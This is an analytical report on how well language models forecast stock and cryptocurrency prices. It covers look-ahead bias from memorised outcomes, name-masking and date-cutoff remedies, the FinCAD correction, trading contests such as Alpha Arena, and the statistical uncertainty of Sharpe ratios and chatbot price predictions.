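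Live forecasts, recorded before the outcome exists, are the only remedy that addresses leaks through the model's weights, the search tool and the data set together. A benchmark that refreshes its test set, as *LEAF* does, still has to reconstruct what was known on each past date. Live testing is slow because confirming a small edge takes hundreds or thousands of independent forecasts, and the model may be obsolete before the test ends.

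**Hiding names and dates** often fails to stop a model from recognising the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the calls. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. It identified one call as the furniture maker Ethan Allen's, along with the year and quarter, from mentions of a wholesale backlog, a large order and a contract division.

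A model that recognises the company is less likely to recall the outcome if it can't also identify the date. GPT-4o identified the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's earnings calls, but for less than 7% of the calls of each of the other six big technology companies. Even without the date, it may know that Nvidia's shares rose sharply over the decade, which is enough to inflate the results of a long backtest.

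Companies are harder to identify from short texts. GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time when given one anonymised headline about a company in the largest tenth. The researchers compare this with 1.4% for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

Masking also removes information that a forecaster would legitimately use, and it can raise or lower scores. Glasserman and Lin, whose work Lopez-Lira and colleagues summarise, found that anonymous headlines gave better forecasts than the originals inside the training period. They attributed this to the model's general impression of a company distracting it from the news. A higher score after masking therefore does not rule out memorisation.

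**Models trained only on older text** avoid the problem by design. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a separate model from scratch for each year, on about 100 billion tokens each. To confirm the cutoffs, the researchers checked that a model with a 2020 cutoff became steadily worse at predicting text written after 2020. They then had each year's model score the next year's headlines and compared the results with those of the newest model, which had look-ahead knowledge of nearly all the outcomes.

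| Model family | Return effect without look-ahead | Return effect with look-ahead | Sharpe ratio without | Sharpe ratio with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.283% | 0.330% | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 0.296% | 0.327% | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned version | 0.059% | 0.097% | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Look-ahead accounts for only 9% to 14% of the contaminated effect in the two stronger families, but nearly 40% in the weakest. The main drawback is that DatedGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, and PIT-4B, with 4 billion, are far smaller than the models whose forecasts people want to evaluate. If Didisheim and colleagues are right, larger models would show more bias. Training one model per year at frontier scale would be extremely expensive.

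**FinCAD** tries to remove the memory while the model writes its answer. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run the model on two prompts in parallel. One contains the financial data. The other contains only the company, the date, the task and an instruction that encourages recall, which an automated search picked because it brought out the most correct memories of stock moves between 2005 and 2015. At each step the program combines the scores that the two prompts give to every possible next token:

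adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" scores 2.0 and "sell" 1.6 based on the data, while they score 3.0 and 1.0 based on memory. With α at 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 for "buy" and 1.9 for "sell", so the decision changes from buy to sell. The program sets α separately for each stock and date. α rises when the model's prediction of the stock's direction on that date is more confident than usual for that stock, and falls to zero otherwise. This is meant to penalise only memories of particular dates, not general opinions such as that Nvidia is a strong company.

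Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five very large US companies. Backtest returns for 2010 to 2020 fell by as much as 67% on average for one model. Returns in 2025 hardly changed for the three larger models. For four of the five models, accuracy on general reasoning tests improved or stayed within 1.7 points of the original.

These results show that FinCAD changes backtests where memorisation is possible, but not that it removes the right amount of influence from memorised outcomes. In the example above, the data also favoured buying, so the correction weakened a sound reading of the data because it matched what the model had memorised. Stable returns in 2025 are weak evidence that the correction is the right size, since α is supposed to fall to about zero after the cutoff, and the method then does almost nothing.

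Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by their backtests and by their 2025 results. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.78 before the correction and 0.85 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with eleven models. FinCAD doubles the computation for each token and needs the scores of all possible tokens, which hosted models generally do not provide.

### Skill that survives the controls

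Some of the measured skill remains in these tests, mainly in judging news. In the regression by Gao and colleagues, a better headline label was associated with a return 0.14 points higher even where the model had no recall, about two thirds of the average effect. In 2024, after Llama's cutoff, the effect was 0.44 points (t = 6.47), twice as large as in the contaminated years, which would be unlikely if memory had produced most of the earlier result. Lopez-Lira and Tang's original headline test started in October 2021, just after the September 2021 cutoff of the early GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The DatedGPT and PIT models also kept most of their signal without any look-ahead.

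Predictions of capital spending held up less well after the cutoff. The effect of Llama's score fell from 0.55 points to 0.23, although it stayed significant. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the later sample was so short that Gao and colleagues had to use industry averages instead of company averages.

This surviving skill is the ability to sort good news from bad across thousands of companies, and its effect is tiny next to the noise in any one stock. If the standard deviation is about 0.8 for the labels and 4.3% for daily returns, an effect of 0.44 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. By the earlier formula, a forecaster who used that signal perfectly would cut the squared error of a no-change forecast by about 0.7%. A portfolio of many stocks could profit from the signal if trading costs were low enough, but the improvement is too small to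 notice in a price forecast. This fits *LEAF*'s finding that no model beat the last price.

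## Trading contests and published chatbot predictions

A model that trades live cannot recall or look up the outcome. It also pays real fees and trades at real prices, which most forecasting benchmarks leave out. But profit is a poor measure of forecasting because it also depends on how much the model bets and borrows, how often it trades, which way the market moves, and luck.

Bet size alone can turn good forecasts into a loss. Suppose three traders make the same 100 forecasts, 55 of them right, and each bet wins or loses the amount staked.

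| Stake on each bet | Result after 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 10% of current wealth | +65% |
| 20% of current wealth | −1% |
| 30% of current wealth | −80% |

Elm Wealth (2026) reports a similar result from a trading game. Five expert traders guessed the direction of markets about as well as Claude and ChatGPT, but their bet sizes varied quite a bit. Among players who competed against the AI models, about half made a profit and 20% went bust.

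Fees can also hide a small amount of skill. A trader who correctly predicts the direction of 1% price moves 55% of the time gains an average of 0.1% of the position per trade before fees. A fee of 0.05% to open the position and another 0.05% to close it cancels that gain.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the AI startup Nof1. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The models traded perpetual futures on six coins, including bitcoin and Dogecoin. These contracts track a coin's price, have no expiry date, and let traders bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money. Nof1 describes the set-up in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

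Every two to three minutes, a program sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. Each model chose the coin, direction, size and leverage, which is the ratio of a position's size to the trader's own money behind it. It also gave a confidence score and an exit plan.

On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259 and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position about 6.5 times the size of the account. Bitcoin rose 2.6% in under 16 hours, which produced a paper profit of $1,756, or 17% of the account. The model made 443 decisions about the position in that time, all of them to hold, so they amount to one bet on bitcoin.

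Trades like this contain forecasts that researchers could score. Claude set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss (a price at which the position closes automatically) of $106,361, with a confidence of 0.72. If the price follows a random walk, it has a 36% chance of reaching the target before the stop-loss, because the target is further away. If the confidence score is meant as a probability of success, researchers could check over many trades whether such scores predict outcomes more accurately than the random walk does. Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to trading results. Qwen3-Max usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest.

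Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports win rates of 25% to 30%. A trader with distant profit targets and tight stop-losses will lose most trades even with average forecasts, so these win rates alone don't show that the models forecast badly.

### Standings that depended on the day

The table compares the accounts around 27 October, when the models' combined results peaked, with two sets of final balances. The first comes from the profits and losses reported by Protos, and the second from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

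| Model | Around 27 October | Final balance, Protos | Final balance, founder's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | about $20,000 or more | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | about $20,000 or more | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | briefly in profit | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | briefly in profit | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | in loss | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | in loss | $3,733 | $4,126 |

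Claude was up 23% on 20 October. A week later, two Chinese models had doubled their money. DeepSeek led at one point with a profit of more than $13,000 but finished with a profit of less than $500. Lists of the final results differ on the order of Grok and Gemini.

Qwen's win was fragile too. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, Azhang wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end". According to Coinlive's *China’s AI Bot Crushes American Built ChatGPT in Crypto Trading Contest*, Qwen finished with a bitcoin position at 20 times leverage, bought at about $104,556. The exchange would have forcibly closed the position if bitcoin had fallen below $100,630, a drop of less than 4%. Bitcoin fell below $100,000 the next day, so if the contest had lasted another day, Qwen would probably have lost the position unless it had sold in time or a stop-loss had limited the damage.

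Fees affected the results less than some accounts suggest. Qwen paid $1,654, so its profit before fees was about $3,900. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331, but it would have lost more than $4,300 even without fees. Bitcoin's price changed little over the contest, so holding it would have beaten all four losing models.

*Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post on the contest, used a simulation to estimate how much luck could explain. The simulated trader made random trades on the same coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. It matched the leading model's profit at the late-October peak in about 10% of runs. At that rate, at least one of six independent random traders would do so 47% of the time. The contest's final results looked no better than random trading.

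### Later seasons and other arenas

Nof1 ran a second contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both contests, describes a better design in which eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model ran in four versions with $10,000 apiece: a baseline, one with strict stop-losses, one that showed the model the other models' results, and one that allowed maximum leverage.

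Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their money (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Grok 4.20 gained 34.6% in the version that showed models their rivals' results but 12.1% over all four versions, so its other three accounts gained an average of less than 5%. In that same version, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418, although Qwen had won the first contest with only 43. A trading style that changes this much between contests is a weak basis for predicting the next result. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026.

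The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading arenas for language models. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. With six or eight models in each arena, at least one is almost certain to make money even if none has skill.

These contests might understate what language models can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the models lack a hedge fund's private research and better trade execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that a firm with a working strategy would keep it secret. Both points are reasonable, but they only explain why public evidence of skill might be missing.

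### The uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio

Contests often report the Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of volatility, because it adjusts for leverage, though it does not remove luck. Doubling every position doubles both the return and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same before fees and borrowing costs.

Suppose a model trades for four months, or 84 trading days, and its daily returns average 0.126% above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 1%.

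1. The daily ratio is 0.126 / 1 = 0.126. Multiplying by √252, for the trading days in a year, gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0, which most fund managers would be delighted with.
2. The standard error of the average daily return is 1% / √84 = 0.109%.
3. Converted to an annual ratio in the same way, that is a standard error of about 1.7.
4. The 95% interval is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.7, or roughly −1.4 to 5.4.

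The model gained about 11% in four months, but this result is compatible with the model having no skill or losing money in the long run. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is 1 / √(years of data). Rare large losses make the estimate less reliable than the rule implies. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, resampled the returns of 26 runs, each lasting roughly a year. The median 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, almost exactly what the rule gives.

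A researcher needs about two years of trading to have an 80% chance of detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 2, and nearly eight years for a true ratio of 1. Over a 17-day contest in a market that never closes, the estimated Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 4.6, so a model's measured ratio would have to exceed 9 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Chinese stocks with the names removed

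A longer test requires past data, which the models may remember from training. To address this, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid the identity of every stock in *From Knowing to Doing*. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, the AI company StepFun and other institutions, had ten models trade stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each model started with one million yuan in a simulated account and could not bet against stocks.

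The program replaced each stock's code with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. When a model requested figures, the program translated the alias back, fetched them and hid the names again before returning the figures. The models received only prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them.

Hiding names often fails with news or earnings calls, but it worked better here. When ten models tried to identify the stocks and dates in 200 masked samples, none named the right stock more than 3% of the time. One model bought stocks when given only their real codes and no market data, but kept everything in cash when given aliases instead.

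The table gives each model's median total return and Sharpe ratio. The last column shows the part of the return, in percentage points, that came from picking particular stocks.

| Model | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | 1.13 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | 0.98 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | 1.15 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | 0.98 | +0.2 |
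| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | 0.89 | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 | +36.9% | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | 0.49 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | 0.29 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | 0.19 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 0.10 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 | −77.8 |

Five models beat the index, three of them by more than 24 points. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues calculated how much all stocks moved together each day, and how much extra return went to stocks with certain traits, such as high volatility or strong recent gains. They attributed the rest of each model's return to stock selection, or alpha. Only Claude Opus 4.7's alpha was not negative, and at +0.2 it was effectively zero. The models that beat the index held the kinds of stock that happened to do well.

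The four models with the worst selection also traded the most. Gemini's trades added up to about 101 times the value of its portfolio each year. At the simulator's average charge of 0.1%, that costs about 22 percentage points over the whole test, compared with about 3 for GPT-5.5.

The 548 trading days contain far fewer than 548 independent bets. The CSI 300 rose 24.3% and 12.1% in two stretches of about two months each, in autumn 2024 and summer 2025, which together account for slightly more than the index's entire gain. A model's result therefore depended heavily on what it held during those two rallies. The models also tended to make the same bet, since as a group they strongly favoured stocks that had recently moved a lot, so ten such portfolios in one market are much closer to one independent test than to ten.

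The evidence is weak when measured by the information ratio, which is a Sharpe ratio for the return above the index. Qwen3.6-Plus had a ratio of 0.48, but with about 2.2 years of data the standard error is about 0.68, so its 48-point lead is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. Kimi's ratio of −0.77 is not significant either. Of the 18 conventional forecasting models in the same test, 14 beat the index, but none had a significant ratio.

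In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than these results support. The results show no sign of stock-picking skill when a model receives only anonymous price histories, and an analyst who didn't know the company's name or earnings would struggle too.

Wang's study gives the models news as well. It covers six models in 91 simulated runs on 56 large US stocks, in a rising market, a falling one and a crash. For each decision, Wang compared the chosen stock's performance with that of random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill. No run had a significant alpha, and exposure to the market and to styles such as growth accounted for a median 78% of the return.

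Repeated runs also showed how noisy a single result is. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Prompt wording also changed the profit without changing the model's ability to forecast. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut its share in stocks by about 30 points and its largest loss by 9.4 points.

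### Asking a chatbot for bitcoin's price

News sites regularly ask chatbots to predict prices. The publication dates of these articles prove that the forecasts came before the outcomes, which is an advantage over most academic tests. Daodu (2026), in *AI Price Prediction*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok whether bitcoin was worth buying for someone who planned to hold it for three years. The article appeared on 9 November 2026, when bitcoin stood at $75,034. The last column below, which is not from the article, gives the calculated chance that a random walk with no drift and 2.5% daily volatility would end 2027 inside the chatbot's range.

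| Chatbot | Target, end of 2026 | Target, end of 2027 | Range, end of 2027 | Chance under a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $85,000 | $120,000 | $45,000–160,000 | 77% |
| Claude | $72,000 | $105,000 | $55,000–140,000 | 62% |
| Grok | $68,000 | $110,000 | $70,000–155,000 | 48% |

The targets for the end of 2026 are 13% above, 4% below and 9% below the price on the day. At that volatility, the last-value forecast would miss by about 14% on average over the 52 days to the end of the year. The year-end price will rank the three targets by accuracy, but a single outcome is almost no evidence of which chatbot forecasts better.

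For the end of 2027, all three expect gains of 40% to 60%, with the same optimism as in the controlled tests. Bitcoin's fall in 2026 shows the risk of such forecasts. By 9 November it was down 14.4% for the year, which implies a starting price of about $87,700. A last-value forecast made at New Year was therefore about 17% too high, and any forecast of a gain was further off.

The ranges are more informative than the targets only if the chatbot attaches a probability to them. Grok's 80% range looks much too narrow, as language models' ranges often are. Its lower end is only 7% below the price on the day, and Grok's target for the end of 2026 is below the range.

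The interval score, a standard formula, can rank the ranges if they have a stated probability. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and a lower score is better. If bitcoin ends 2027 at $60,000, ChatGPT scores 115,000, Claude 85,000 and Grok 185,000. If it ends at $100,000, Claude and Grok tie at 85,000, and ChatGPT scores worse because its range is wider.

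To make such polls scorable, a news site would need to publish the exact prompt, the model version (since "ChatGPT" could mean several models) and whether the model could search the web. The site would also need to run each prompt several times, record the price at the moment of asking, name the exchange and time whose price will settle the forecast, and ask the model whether its target is a median or a plausible scenario.

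The site would then have to score every poll, including the unremarkable ones, and compare it with the last-value forecast. Most importantly, it would need many separate settlement dates. Fifty articles about bitcoin's price at the end of 2027 will all be scored against the same price, whereas a weekly question about the price seven days ahead would produce about 52 outcomes a year.
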